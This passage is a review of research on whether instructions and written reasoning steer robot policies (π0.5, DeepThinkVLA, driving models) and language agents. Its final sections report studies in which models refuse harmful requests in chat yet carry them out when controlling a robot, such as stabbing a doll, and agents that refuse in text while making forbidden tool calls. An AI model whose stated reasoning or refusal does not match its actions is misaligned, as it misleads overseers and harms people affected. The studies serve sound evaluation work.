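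Grant and colleagues computed each edit from successful runs in the same scene. Each edit restores a choice among tasks the robot has already learned, and no other instruction competed with it.

Small words such as "not" had much less influence than the name of the task. π0.5 did the task in 29 of 30 episodes when told "do not" do it, slightly more often than when told to do it (26 of 30). The robot apparently responds to the familiar words and ignores the negation. It could easily ignore adverbs too. Grant and colleagues give no separate result for their prompt "Move slowly" and report no speeds.

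### Cutting the routes from text to action

In π0.5, an instruction can reach the movement commands in two ways. The action tokens can attend to the text directly. Or the image tokens can attend to the text first, and the action tokens then attend to the image tokens. Shi and colleagues blocked these connections separately and together, with 200 episodes in each LIBERO suite:

| Connections left in π0.5 | Long | Goal | Spatial | Object |
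|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Text reaches the action only through the image tokens | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Text reaches the action only directly | 0.0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| Text doesn't reach the action | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |
| Action tokens can't attend to the images | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Goal suite is the best test because the robot needs the words to succeed. Blocking direct access to the text made no difference, but blocking the exchange between text and images reduced success to about 10%, as if there were no instruction. So in these familiar scenes, π0.5 gets its instruction through the image tokens.

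On the long tasks, the robot succeeded 71.5% of the time with no access to the text, about as often as when Fang and colleagues deleted the instruction. With only the direct route open, it never succeeded. Partial access to the text was worse than none, so blocking must do more than remove information. Text tokens that have never exchanged information with the images may be in a state the action expert can't handle. A drop in success after a connection is cut therefore may not mean that the connection is necessary.

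OpenVLA failed completely in every suite when its action tokens couldn't attend to the prompt. Its images come before the text, and each token can attend only to earlier ones, so the image tokens contain no information from the instruction, and the prompt tokens combine the two. Blocking attention to the prompt therefore also blocks access to this combined information, so the failure doesn't show that losing the user's words was the cause.

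Zhang and colleagues blocked the same two routes in π0.5 after moving the target object. They counted how often the gripper first closed on the target, leaving out cases in which the object had landed in a place familiar from another task. Without blocking, this happened in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the instruction from reaching the image tokens lowered the count to 0, while blocking it from reaching the action tokens directly raised the count to 64.

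Through the image tokens, the word "butter" drew the arm towards the butter in view, but through the direct route it drew the arm towards where the butter had stood in training. This conflict isn't visible in the original scenes, where both places are the same. In those scenes, the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route cut. In π0, whose attention doesn't follow a moved object, neither cut produced any reaches to the new position.

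This fits the results of Shi and colleagues. In the Object suite, opening only the direct route raised success from 46.0% to 71.5%, so that route carries some information about the named object. A remembered location is useful in a familiar scene.

A knockout shows what happens when a route is gone, but the same measurement can also adjust its strength. Zhang and colleagues run the action expert with and without each route at every step of flow matching and combine the predicted velocities:

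guided v = v + a · (v − v without the image route) − b · (v − v without the direct route)

The first bracket is the image route's contribution, which they multiply by a = 5. The second is the direct route's contribution, which they remove by setting b = 1. For the image route, they block only the object names in the instruction, and only for the main camera.

With guidance, the robot's first grasp landed on the right object in 52.6% of episodes with moved objects in the Object suite, up from 22.0%, and task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. The robot reached a moved carton of milk in 46 of 50 episodes with guidance and never without it. Average success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The method needs no retraining, so π0.5 must already have had much of the ability to reach moved objects.

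Guidance didn't help with every object. π0.5's attention from the words "BBQ sauce" barely favours the BBQ sauce, so guidance has little to amplify.

Strengthening the whole instruction can make the robot less likely to follow it. An earlier method does this with the kind of guidance that π0.7 uses for its labels. With it, the robot reached the moved alphabet soup in 5 of 50 episodes, down from 21. In most episodes it took the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place. The method strengthened the instruction's wrong association with that place as well as its correct association with the soup.

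No one has blocked these routes for a manner word such as "gently". It may depend on the direct route because, unlike "butter", it doesn't match a patch of the image. But it could also reach the action tokens through the image tokens, which on the Goal suite carried everything the robot needed to choose a task, including whether to open something or put something down. If "gently" does rely on the direct route, the guidance above would weaken it, because b = 1 removes everything the action tokens read directly from the text.

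### Why a push can work when the word does not

Steering with "slow" neurons lowered the predicted speed, and writing "slow" in the instruction had less effect. These results are compatible because the word must first activate the concept inside the model, and the concept must then change the movement commands. Steering skips the first step. If the arm responds to steering but not to the word, the concept can affect movement, but the word either fails to activate it or activates it too weakly.

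Strength clearly matters for some states. Grant and colleagues mixed the action expert's own state with its state from another task. The robot followed the other task in 4 of 35 episodes when that task's state made up a quarter of the mix, and in 34 when it made up half. A small share often disturbed the robot without redirecting it. The word "slowly" may likewise produce a state too weak to affect movement, while fixing six neurons at 10 for the whole task is strong enough to affect it.

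The word "slowly" may also compete with what the model learned from demonstrations. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a remembered location usually influenced movement more than the object in view did. A familiar scene probably also leads the model to move at a familiar speed, since demonstrations of a task tend to look alike. "Slowly" would then have to override a speed that every recording of the scene has reinforced.

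The steering results may not reflect how the model normally works, because overwriting neurons can put it in a state that no instruction would produce. The states that Grant and colleagues injected were far outside the usual range. By one measure, their distance from typical activations was 46.9, compared with 18.0 for natural states. Random changes of the same size don't have the same effect, so the content of the change matters. But if a concept moves the arm only at unnatural strength, the model doesn't use that concept in practice.

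Häon and colleagues don't report how active their "slow" neurons are when the instruction contains the word. Measuring this activity would distinguish between these explanations. If the neurons stay inactive, π0-FAST isn't connecting the word with the concept. If they become active, gradually raising their activation from that level would show how much more is needed to slow the arm.

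## Whether a robot's written reasoning decides its next movement

Steering a "slow" neuron requires access to the model's activations and a guess about what the neuron does. Before they move, some VLAs write a short text that anyone can read and edit. For "gently put the mug on the plate", the text might be "The mug is in the gripper. Lower it slowly onto the plate." This text may look sensible without controlling how the arm moves. One way to test whether it does is to replace "slowly" with "quickly" and check whether the arm moves faster.

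### How the text reaches the arm

DeepThinkVLA, a model that appears in several of these experiments, has 2.9 billion parameters and builds on PaliGemma, as π0 does. Every ten steps it receives new images and writes a few sentences that name the objects and the next motion. It then predicts ten commands in one pass from the images, the instruction and the text it has just written. With z for the reasoning text and the earlier symbols for the rest, the probability of a text and an action chunk together is

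π(z, A | o, ℓ) = π(z | o, ℓ) · π(A | z, o, ℓ)

The second factor still contains the images and the instruction, so the model can predict the movement well without using z. But when π0.5 runs with its subtask stage, that factor no longer includes the user's instruction.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained a version of π0 to write plans. They had Google's Gemini model watch each demonstration, divide it into steps and write a one-sentence plan for each step. The training loss was

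L = 0.5 · L(text) + 0.5 · L(action)

The first term penalises wrong words in the plan, and the second is the usual imitation loss, so neither measures whether the movement fits the plan. As with the instruction, the model learns to use the plan only as far as it helps predict the recording, for instance by revealing which step the operator had reached. When the robot acts, the model writes the plan from the same images and instruction it already has, so reading the plan adds "computation, not information" (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026, *TacitVLA*).

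### Useful text and faithful text

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves the policy's performance and faithful if it reflects how the policy chose its action. Reasoning can have either property without the other. For example, learning to describe scenes may improve a model's backbone even if the action expert never uses the descriptions, and a robot that follows its own text exactly will do badly if the text is wrong.

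Their strict definition of faithfulness is causal. In their driving model, the text has three parts: a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a chosen manoeuvre such as "lane keeping" (z₃). The action a is the car's path. If someone overwrites part k by hand, which the notation do(…) expresses, a faithful policy satisfies

p(a | do(zₖ = z′ₖ), o, earlier parts) = average of p(a | z₃) over the later parts that follow from z′ₖ

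If someone replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must turn right, even if it would have stayed in its lane based on the image alone.

No useful policy could meet this definition literally, because the path on the right-hand side depends only on z₃, and words like "turn right" don't contain the position of the corner. A more workable test is to keep the image as an input, edit the text, and check whether the movement changes in the direction the edit implies. This applies the adherence formula to the model's own text instead of the user's instruction.

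### Swapping object names

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, ran such a test with DeepThinkVLA on LIBERO's Goal suite. They used a program to replace every object name in the instruction or the reasoning text with another from a fixed list, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". In one condition, they gave the model a corrupted instruction but, each time it was about to act, inserted the reasoning it would have written for the correct instruction and the current image. Each condition had 600 episodes, and an episode counted as a success only if the model completed the original task.

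| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written by the model | 97.3% |
| Correct | Written by the model, then names swapped | 76.5% |
| Names swapped | Written by the model from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Names swapped | Written for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two conditions had identical instructions and starting states. All ten tasks share one scene, so in the last condition only the inserted text identified the original task. The gain of 47.8 percentage points must therefore come from the content of that text. Success rose on every task, from 10 points for putting the wine bottle on the rack to 86.7 points for turning on the stove.

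The written reasoning did not fully determine the robot's movements. Before the run, Trinh and colleagues predicted that the correct text would bring the success rate to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but the rate was 38 points below normal. The wrong instruction may still have influenced the robot, or two conflicting texts may disturb the model. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

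The 20.8 points lost by swapping names in the text alone may understate the text's influence, because most names on the list belong to objects that aren't in the Goal scene. The researchers inspected five episodes in which the correct instruction was to turn on the stove. In three, the altered text named an absent object (a basket, a moka pot or milk), and the robot still turned on the stove. In the other two, the text named the cream cheese, which was in the scene, and the robot went for it.

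In earlier runs on all four suites, swapping names in the reasoning text lowered success by 19.3 points on Goal but only 6.2 on Spatial, 4.7 on Long and 3.2 on Object. Instruction swaps showed the same pattern, with the largest effect on Goal, where the picture alone doesn't show which task to do.

Reasoning text has even more influence in some other models. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of GraspVLA in which the reasoning text described one task and the instruction another. The robot completed the task described in the text in 94.2% of trials and never completed the one in the instruction. They also cite an early reasoning VLA whose success rate on its hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80% when people corrected its reasoning text.

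### Better text, same success

With correct instructions, the content of DeepThinkVLA's text seems to matter much less. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced the text in 100 episodes. The robot succeeded in 86% with its own text, 89% with corrected text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text at all. It also succeeded in 91% when they inverted the intended action, for example by changing "grasp" to "release". With only 100 episodes, the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 10 points in either direction.

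The edits did change the model's output. The gripper command differed from the original run in 22.2% of action chunks with the gibberish edit and in 18.8% with the inverted action. In the terms used for instructions, the model was sensitive to the language but did not adhere to it.

Karnik and colleagues also built TRUST, a second model that estimates whether an unfinished text will be correct when finished, and shifts the choice of the next words accordingly. It raised the share of correct claims about whether the robot was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%. But task success over 1,509 episodes went from 78.9% to 78.3%. With the improved text, the robot succeeded in 68 episodes it had previously failed, but failed in 77 where it had previously succeeded.

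They then compared the intentions in the model's text with how the robot's fingers moved. About 81% of the texts contained an intention to grasp or release something. In the next action chunk, the fingers moved as intended 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and otherwise moved less than 2 millimetres. These small movements aren't necessarily failures, because a chunk lasts only ten steps and the text may describe grasping a pot while the hand is still on its way there, but this is a less plausible explanation for movement in the opposite direction.

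The correct instruction probably explains much of the difference from the name swaps, since a robot given the right task doesn't need the text to identify it. The choice of tasks may explain some of the rest. With correct instructions, the swaps in the text lowered scores by about 8 points on average across the four LIBERO suites. For similar edits to object names, Karnik and colleagues' confidence interval runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7, so the two studies still don't quite agree.

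### Choosing a direction and following a path

Text can control one part of an action much more than another. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), from the carmaker Li Auto, tested a driving model on choosing a navigation command and on drawing a path to a target. When they replaced the model's reasoning with a mismatched text, its F1 score for commands, which combines missed and wrong answers, fell from 72.1% to 11.8%. Reversing only the direction words lowered it to 16.8%. The path's average error rose only from 1.83 metres to 2.00 with the mismatched text and to 1.88 with the reversed words.

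They also measured how much the text raises the probability of the correct decision d:

c = log p(d | image, prompt, text) − log p(d | image, prompt, blank text)

For commands, c was 1.81, which makes the correct command about six times as probable with the text as without it. For paths, c was 0.09. The difference is probably because the command nearly repeats the text's conclusion, while the path depends on the shape of the road, which a few sentences can't specify. This result is discouraging for manner words such as "softly", because how softly a mug lands depends on the continuous commands rather than a choice between named options.

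Text can affect continuous movement, though. As NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 1.5 approached a yellow left-turn arrow, it generated text calling for acceleration because the light for straight traffic was green. When Karnik and colleagues inserted text that mentioned the arrow and called for a stop, the model predicted that the car would slow down. In simulated driving, TRUST lowered the collision rate on 300 difficult clips from 15.3% to 10.7%.

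TRUST raised the number of statements containing "slow down", "stop", "yield" or "decelerate" from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total speed lost in the second after these statements rose from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second. The number of statements grew 2.2-fold and the speed lost grew 2.9-fold, so most of the extra braking came from more frequent statements and the rest from a stronger response to each one.

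### Picking the movement that fits the plan

Wu and colleagues treat the plan as the standard and look for a movement that matches it. On familiar tasks their model's plans were always correct, and most failures came from the arm, which might grasp the cream cheese when the plan called for soup. Because the model generates actions with some randomness, the same plan can lead to different movements. Their method, SEAL, makes use of this:

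1. The model generates ten candidate movements for one plan.
2. A simulator runs each candidate until the point where the model would write its next plan.
3. GPT-4o receives the plan, the first image of the episode and the predicted final image, and judges whether the movement has fulfilled the plan.
4. The robot carries out the first candidate that GPT-4o accepts.

With SEAL, the robot succeeded in 94–97% of attempts at familiar tasks. The gains were larger on new combinations, such as putting A and C in a basket after training on A with B and on C alone. On these combinations, increasing the number of candidates from one to ten raised success by 15%. When the camera view and background changed, SEAL's success rate was only 45%, but this was over 17% better than the next-best method.

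These results depend on nearly perfect predictions, because the candidates ran in copies of the simulator used for the test. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them. Checking ten candidates also takes 347 milliseconds, and GPT-4o can misjudge fine contact or hidden objects. If all ten candidates are bad, SEAL can't choose a good one.

Like TempoBridge, SEAL uses an added component to make words control movement and does not change how the policy itself uses them. In its present form, it would not help a robot follow the word "gently", because GPT-4o checks only where the mug ends up, as LIBERO's success conditions do.

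### Rewarding text that matches the driving

Foutter and colleagues instead used training to try to improve the match between written reasoning and movement. They first compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. For 200 driving scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions' written reasoning differed and whether each text fitted the scene. Reinforcement learning often made the predicted path more accurate even when the text was unchanged or worse, so a more accurate path was not reliable evidence of better reasoning.

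They then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to judge five links: between the image and the scene description, the description and the justification, the justification and the manoeuvre, the manoeuvre and the path, and the justification and the path. Gemini supplied the training labels, which agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87–95% of cases, depending on the link. The critic's judgements became part of the reward for a driving model:

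reward = −(path error) + log c₁ + log c₂ + log c₃ + log c₄ + log c₅

Each c is the critic's estimate of the probability that a link is consistent. At 0.9, a link costs the model only 0.1, but at 0.1 it costs 2.3, so one clear contradiction weighs heavily. (A further term rewards the correct format.)

When the model was trained on American roads and tested on German ones, 61.4% of its outputs were consistent throughout, compared with 43.4% with a reward that measured only path accuracy. The path error was about 4% larger. Gemini also judged these outputs, so any bias it has affects both the training and the test.

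To test rare situations, the researchers used Gemini to paint hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio responded appropriately and consistently, in both text and path, in 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. This difference, about five scenes against three, is the 1.6-fold gain in the paper's abstract. The paths alone give somewhat better evidence. They were appropriate in 31.8% of scenes after training with Pinocchio, 24.2% after training with the reward for path accuracy, and 15.4% for Alpamayo.

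A high score from the critic doesn't show that the text controls the car. A policy that chose its path from the image and separately generated text to fit that path would pass all five checks, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. Their hazard test also can't show whether the text controls the car, because it changes the image and not the text.

### When reasoning helps without steering

Writing out the reasoning before the decision can make a capable policy worse. Lin and colleagues compared versions of their driving model from different stages of training. Reasoning first raised the weakest version's score for navigation commands from 63.7% to 68.9%, but lowered the strongest version's from 73.5% to 72.1%. When the strongest version learned to decide first and explain afterwards, it scored 74.5%. Since an explanation written after the decision can't influence it, the gain over 73.5% must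 come from training.

More concise and better organised text raised the score for reasoning first to 73.9%, so poor text was part of the problem. Lin and colleagues' test with a robot arm doesn't show the harm to strong models, although they describe it as common to driving and robot arms. On LIBERO-90, OpenVLA succeeded in 62.0% of attempts without reasoning, 67.1% with reasoning first and 69.2% with the explanation last.

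Lu and colleagues better isolated the effect of reading the text. They trained two policies on the same sequences of images, reasoning text and actions, varying only whether the action expert could attend to the current text. They trained a third policy without reasoning text.

| Test | No reasoning in training | Action expert reads the current text | Action expert can't read it |
|---|---|---|---|
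| LIBERO-Plus, success | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% |
| Simulated driving, scene score | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% |
| RoboMME counting tasks, success | 79.0% | 86.7% | 89.5% |
| RMBench "Press Button", success | 7.7% | 73.3% | 74.3% |

Training the model to write out its reasoning helped in all four tests, but access to the current text made little difference. The training probably helps by improving the backbone's internal vectors, which the action expert uses with or without the text. Skipping the text cut the time before each action chunk on LIBERO from 495 to 147 milliseconds.

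In the last two tests, earlier texts stay in the model's input as a record of what it has done. "Press Button" requires the robot to count its presses, and the current image doesn't show the count. There the text does guide the action, but as a memory of previous steps. The equal scores also don't prove that the policy given its current text ignores that text, and a false text might still mislead the policy.

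The content of the training text also matters. In *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), adding descriptions of the hand's movement raised success on the VLABench benchmark by 4.1 points from 19.0%, and adding the hand's path as coordinates raised it by 4.8 points. Adding only goals, plans, subtasks or general reasoning lowered it by about one point each. A manner word would also fit most naturally in a movement description.

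More reasoning text can make a robot perform worse. When the same team pretrained a model on four large, automatically annotated datasets and had it write its reasoning before acting, it did worse than a model without this pretraining. Their final model learns from reasoning text but can act without writing any. It reached 86.9% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 70.8% for a version trained without reasoning. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) likewise uses reasoning only during training. In *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (2026), a real robot arm that reasoned about every available kind of information did 31% worse in cluttered scenes with unfamiliar objects.

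### Whether "gently" could work through the text

Reasoning text can affect a robot's next movement when the policy uses the text to compute the action and the text determines something the other inputs leave ambiguous. In LIBERO's Goal suite, naming the task in the reasoning text has this effect when the instruction is wrong. Naming an object mostly has no such effect when the scene is familiar and the instruction is correct. In a policy like TacitVLA, the current text cannot affect the current movement at all.

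By this standard, "gently" has one advantage over "mug", since a robot can rarely infer it from the picture. But even with suitable training data, the model must first include the word in its reasoning text. For SEAL, Wu and colleagues asked Gemini for a "brief action description", with examples such as picking something up or placing it somewhere. A model that learns to write such plans will probably leave out "gently".

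None of these robot-arm experiments tested manner words. Trinh and colleagues swapped object names, and Karnik and colleagues edited claims about grasps, objects, positions and actions. The braking statements in the driving tests come closest, but "slow down" there is a decision to brake, not a way of carrying out another action. Under Pinocchio's labelling rules, "Soft language is not a kinematic claim", so a justification such as "proceeds carefully" would probably pass at any speed.

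An experimenter could test this directly with DeepThinkVLA by keeping the instruction fixed, inserting "slowly" or "quickly" into the model's written sentence about its next motion, and measuring the gripper's speed. The experimenter could then put the same words in the instruction instead. If they changed the speed only when placed in the reasoning, the model would be failing to carry them over from the instruction. "Gently" would be harder to test because the model's commands don't specify force.

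## Whether language agents do what they say

In most VLAs, reasoning text has to become continuous movement before it has any effect, and it may lose its influence at that step. Language agents don't have this step, because their actions are text too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a harness, a program that calls the model, runs the tool calls it outputs and returns the results. The action may be a poker move, a database query or a line of robot code. The model can easily write any of these, so a lack of motor skill can't explain why an agent states one thing and does another.

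### A correct calculation and the wrong button

Researchers call it the knowing-doing gap when a model works out what to do and then does something else. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured it in Gemma 2 27B, an older open model from Google. The model played a game with several buttons, each with its own average reward, and had to find the best one by trying them. A standard strategy, the upper confidence bound (UCB), gives each button b a score:

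U(b) = average reward from b + c · √(ln t / n(b))

Here, t is the number of presses so far, n(b) is how often the player has pressed button b, and c is a constant. The second term favours buttons the player has rarely pressed, and an untried button automatically gets the highest score. The player then presses the button with the highest score.

Schmied and colleagues had the model write out this method, compute the scores and choose a button, in 64 games of 50 steps each. Its calculation gave the correct button in 87% of cases. In those cases, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time and the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64%).

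In these errors, the model kept returning to a button that had already given a reward, much as π0.5 reaches for the object it usually picks up in a familiar scene. When Schmied and colleagues trained smaller versions of Gemma by rewarding good play, the models tried more of the buttons.

In a similar test with three buttons, *PaperGuide* (2026) reports that the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B reasoned correctly in 13.7% of steps and pressed the right button in 41.6% of those, compared with 33% for guessing. After training as an agent that reads research papers, the model reasoned correctly in 16.5% of steps and acted correctly in 50.3% of those. For a model this small, most failures are in the reasoning, before it chooses an action.

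### Knowing the problem but not the amount

More recent models also fail to act well on correct beliefs, but it is harder to tell how much they know. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had four models manage an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Hidden problems, such as a blocked port or a failing supplier, affected deliveries. Each week the model had to explain its reasoning before placing an order, and a grader checked which problems it had named.

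Deb and Krishnan scored each model's total cost against two simple programs. One ignored all warning signs, and the other, the reference program, computed the probability of each hidden problem from the same reports the model received:

skill = (cost when ignoring signs − model's cost) / (cost when ignoring signs − reference cost)

In one episode, ignoring the signs cost $9,101, while the reference program spent $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Sonnet 5 therefore saved 26% as much as the reference program did, a skill of 0.26. All four models named 84–88% of the problems, usually in the week the problems began. Yet average skill ranged from 0.62 for GPT-5.4 to −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which would have spent less by ignoring the signs.

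During long disruptions, the models ran out of stock in 34–43% of the weeks in which they had correctly named a problem. This doesn't mean they failed to respond, because severe problems are both easier to notice and more likely to cause stockouts. That is why, across all problem weeks, Claude Sonnet 5 ran out more often in those it diagnosed (34%) than in those it missed (19%). Some models responded too strongly. After a two-week canal closure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro bought so much extra stock and protection that the costs continued long after the canal reopened.

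The fact that a port is blocked isn't enough to determine how many units to order. The reference program had the exact probabilities of each problem, while the models had only a description in words. Similarly, "gently" doesn't specify how much force to use, so a robot may correctly reduce its grip but still use enough force to crush the object or too little to hold it.

### Plans that agents declare and abandon

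A plan is easier to compare with behaviour because it lists the actions in advance. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on household tasks in a simulator (ALFWorld), two sets of web tasks and a set of software repairs. Each model first wrote a plan, then acted one step at a time with the plan in its input, but nothing forced it to follow it. A program checked whether the model had carried out every planned step that could be matched to an action, in the planned order, allowing extra actions in between.

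According to the abstract, agents preserved the plan in only 22–45% of runs on three of the four benchmarks. In the full results, Gemma 4 did so in 12% of runs on software repairs. On the fourth benchmark, WebArena, agents preserved the plan in 42–68% of runs.

Longer plans fared worse, which is partly a consequence of the scoring. If an agent keeps each step with probability p, independently of the others, it keeps a whole plan of n steps with probability

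pⁿ

At p = 0.85, that is 44% for five steps and 20% for ten. This roughly accounts for DeepSeek-V4's results on ALFWorld, which fell from 37% for plans of four or five steps to 21% for six or seven. It doesn't account for Gemma 4's, which fell from 50% to 5%. Gemma 4 seems to have stopped following longer plans in some more systematic way.

The percentages are also uncertain because it is hard to judge whether an agent followed a plan. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the checking program's agreement with two human annotators on 100 sampled runs was 0.31 and 0.34, and the annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.35. An agent may have good reason to depart from a plan, for instance if it planned to search three cupboards but finds the mug in the first.

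Oota and colleagues then replaced free step-by-step execution with programs that enforce the type of plan the model chose. A program that carries out one fixed plan helped Gemma 4 much more than the other two models. Gemma 4's success on ALFWorld rose from 15% to 52%, while DeepSeek-V4's rose from 48% to 56% and Qwen3.6's from 54% to 55%. DeepSeek-V4 reached 92% with the best program, but that program tries several plans and keeps the best attempt, which explains much of the larger gain.

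### Where the gap lies in a single decision

An agent that states a single decision immediately before acting nearly always follows it. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em and write their decision on a labelled line before each move. Claude Haiku 4.5 then made a different move in 0.7% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 1.8%. DeepSeek-Reasoner, which, unlike the other two, reasons at length without being prompted to, departed from its stated decision in 1.4%, though it wrote the label in only 62% of its responses.

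The same agents look far less consistent when a program extracts their decisions from ordinary prose. A simple text parser found mismatches in 26.4% of Haiku's readable decisions and 22.0% of Flash-Lite's. Agents often mention several moves while thinking, and the parser took the last one, which was often not the move the agent had chosen. Any study that compares a robot's reasoning with its movements could make the same mistake, for example by counting "slowly" as the model's intention when the model had considered and rejected it.

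To locate the remaining gap, Wang had the models write out four things: their estimated chance of winning (E), the pot odds (P), the decision rule and the decision. The pot odds are the price of staying in:

P = amount to call / (pot + amount to call)

The rule was to fold if E < P, raise if E > P + 0.05, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku gave E as 0.42 and P as 0.167, so the rule required a raise. Haiku instead concluded that it should call because its hand seemed weak against several opponents. It then called, so its action matched its conclusion, but the conclusion did not follow from its earlier reasoning.

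Of Haiku's errors in this test, 38% came from misjudging its chance of winning, 33% from misapplying its own rule, and the rest from borderline cases. In 99.5% of the cases where it misapplied the rule, it chose a more cautious move than the rule required. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut these mistakes from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. They made up only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors, so this weakness depends on the model.

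Wang's results don't contradict those of Schmied and colleagues, who compared the model's button press with its calculated scores, not with a stated choice. Gemma 2 may have calculated correctly, concluded that it should press a familiar button, and then pressed it. The gap would then come before the conclusion, as in Wang's results.

The last step in poker is reliable, but it is also easy, because after writing "raise" on the labelled line, the model only has to write "raise" again as its move. A robot's model would have to turn the word "slowly" into a series of target positions 2 millimetres apart, which look nothing like the word. The low mismatch rate in poker is therefore weak evidence about whether a VLA would slow down after writing "slowly".

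### Refusals when a model controls a robot

Refusals can test whether a model acts on a concept rather than on a stated plan. A model that recognises a request as harmful in conversation should also decline to carry it out. Like "gently", "harmful" applies to many objects and tasks, and a model can explain it well without acting on it.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboHarm, a benchmark of five dangerous tasks for a two-armed robot, including putting a pressurised can on a burner, putting a power bank in water, and stabbing a baby doll. The study used seven recent general-purpose models, among them GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. These models control the robot by writing code or numbers, and none is a VLA trained on robot demonstrations.

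| How the model responds | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Written instructions for a user | 73% |
| Written plan, after being told it controls a robot | 84% |
| Python code for the simulated robot, without images | 25% |
| Gripper poses, from camera images | 19% |
| Gripper poses, from camera images and a list of the objects | 18% |
| Joint angles, from camera images | 19% |

The drop was similar on a physical robot. Six models that commanded gripper poses refused 18% of 612 trials, compared with 19% in simulation. When three of them commanded joint angles instead, they refused 41% of 252 trials, compared with 31% in simulation. Part of this difference came from GPT-6 Astra, which refused half of its toaster trials in joint control because it couldn't verify that the toaster was unplugged and cool. GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused every request in text, refused none on the physical robot.

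In the transcripts from the physical robot, Sun and colleagues found three ways in which a model can go ahead with a dangerous task:

- It misses the hazard. GPT-6 Sol never recognised the doll as a doll, and described it as a bag. Misidentification was the most common problem.
- It identifies the object but doesn't infer the consequence. None of the 174 runs in which a model complied with the burner task mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cite these dangers in text.
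- It recognises what it is doing and continues. In three trials, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified the doll and stabbed it anyway.

They also describe a fourth pattern, uncertainty about what an object is, which can lead to a refusal for a doubtful reason. Of 69 refusals to stab the doll that came before any movement, 35 were based on the possibility that it was a real infant. A better view of the doll might have prevented those refusals.

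Stabbing the doll is the weakest of the five tasks as a measure of harm, because it injures nobody. It also goes against the general trend, since two Claude models complied with every user's text request for it, yet the doll drew more refusals than any other object under robot control. Still, it is hard to explain GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour by saying that it judged dolls not to matter, because with the same list of objects it refused in every text sample and attempted the task in every simulated trial with gripper poses.

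Each task had only one wording, and another language model judged the simulated runs. But a few wrong labels could not explain the drop from about three quarters to a quarter or less.

### Refusals in text and calls to tools

Tool calls allow a similar comparison without a robot. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models tools for working with sensitive records in fields such as finance and medicine, then asked them to misuse the tools. They used fixed rules to identify forbidden calls and counted how often a model made one but also refused the request in its final text.

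This happened in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised. When the prompt encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 refused in text 266 times but also made a forbidden call in 211 of those cases (79%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7% of its refusals.

These cases are less clear than they sound because the study scored only the final text, after all the calls had finished. A model may have looked up the records, realised what they were, and then truthfully refused to hand them over. Cartagena and Teixeira consider this unlikely in the 76% of the 219 cases with only one forbidden call, but we'd also expect a single lookup and then a refusal from a model that checks first and decides afterwards.

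Much of the difference between models came from how often they used tools at all. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, while the other five models did so in 21–33%. But Claude made no calls of any kind in 74% of its runs, which raised its score in the same way that standing still would raise a robot's safety score. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden ones only 11–24% of the time.

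Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, avoided the problem of order by running each request separately as a conversation and with tools. Their main measure is

divergence = requests refused in text that lead to an unsafe call / all requests refused in text

Divergence counts only requests that the model refused in text, so a low refusal rate doesn't inflate it. Across five open models, divergence ranged from 10% to 52% under ordinary prompting. How often a model refused in text was a poor guide to its divergence. Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 70B both refused about three quarters of harmful requests, but their divergence was 52% and 23%.

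Command R 7B had the lowest divergence, 10%, because it rarely called tools, not because it chose its calls better. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

### Restoring the refusal signal

Gupta and colleagues then looked for an internal cause. In each model, they averaged the activations for harmful text requests and for harmless ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the refusal direction r. The refusal signal for a new prompt is x · r, the component of its activation vector x along r.

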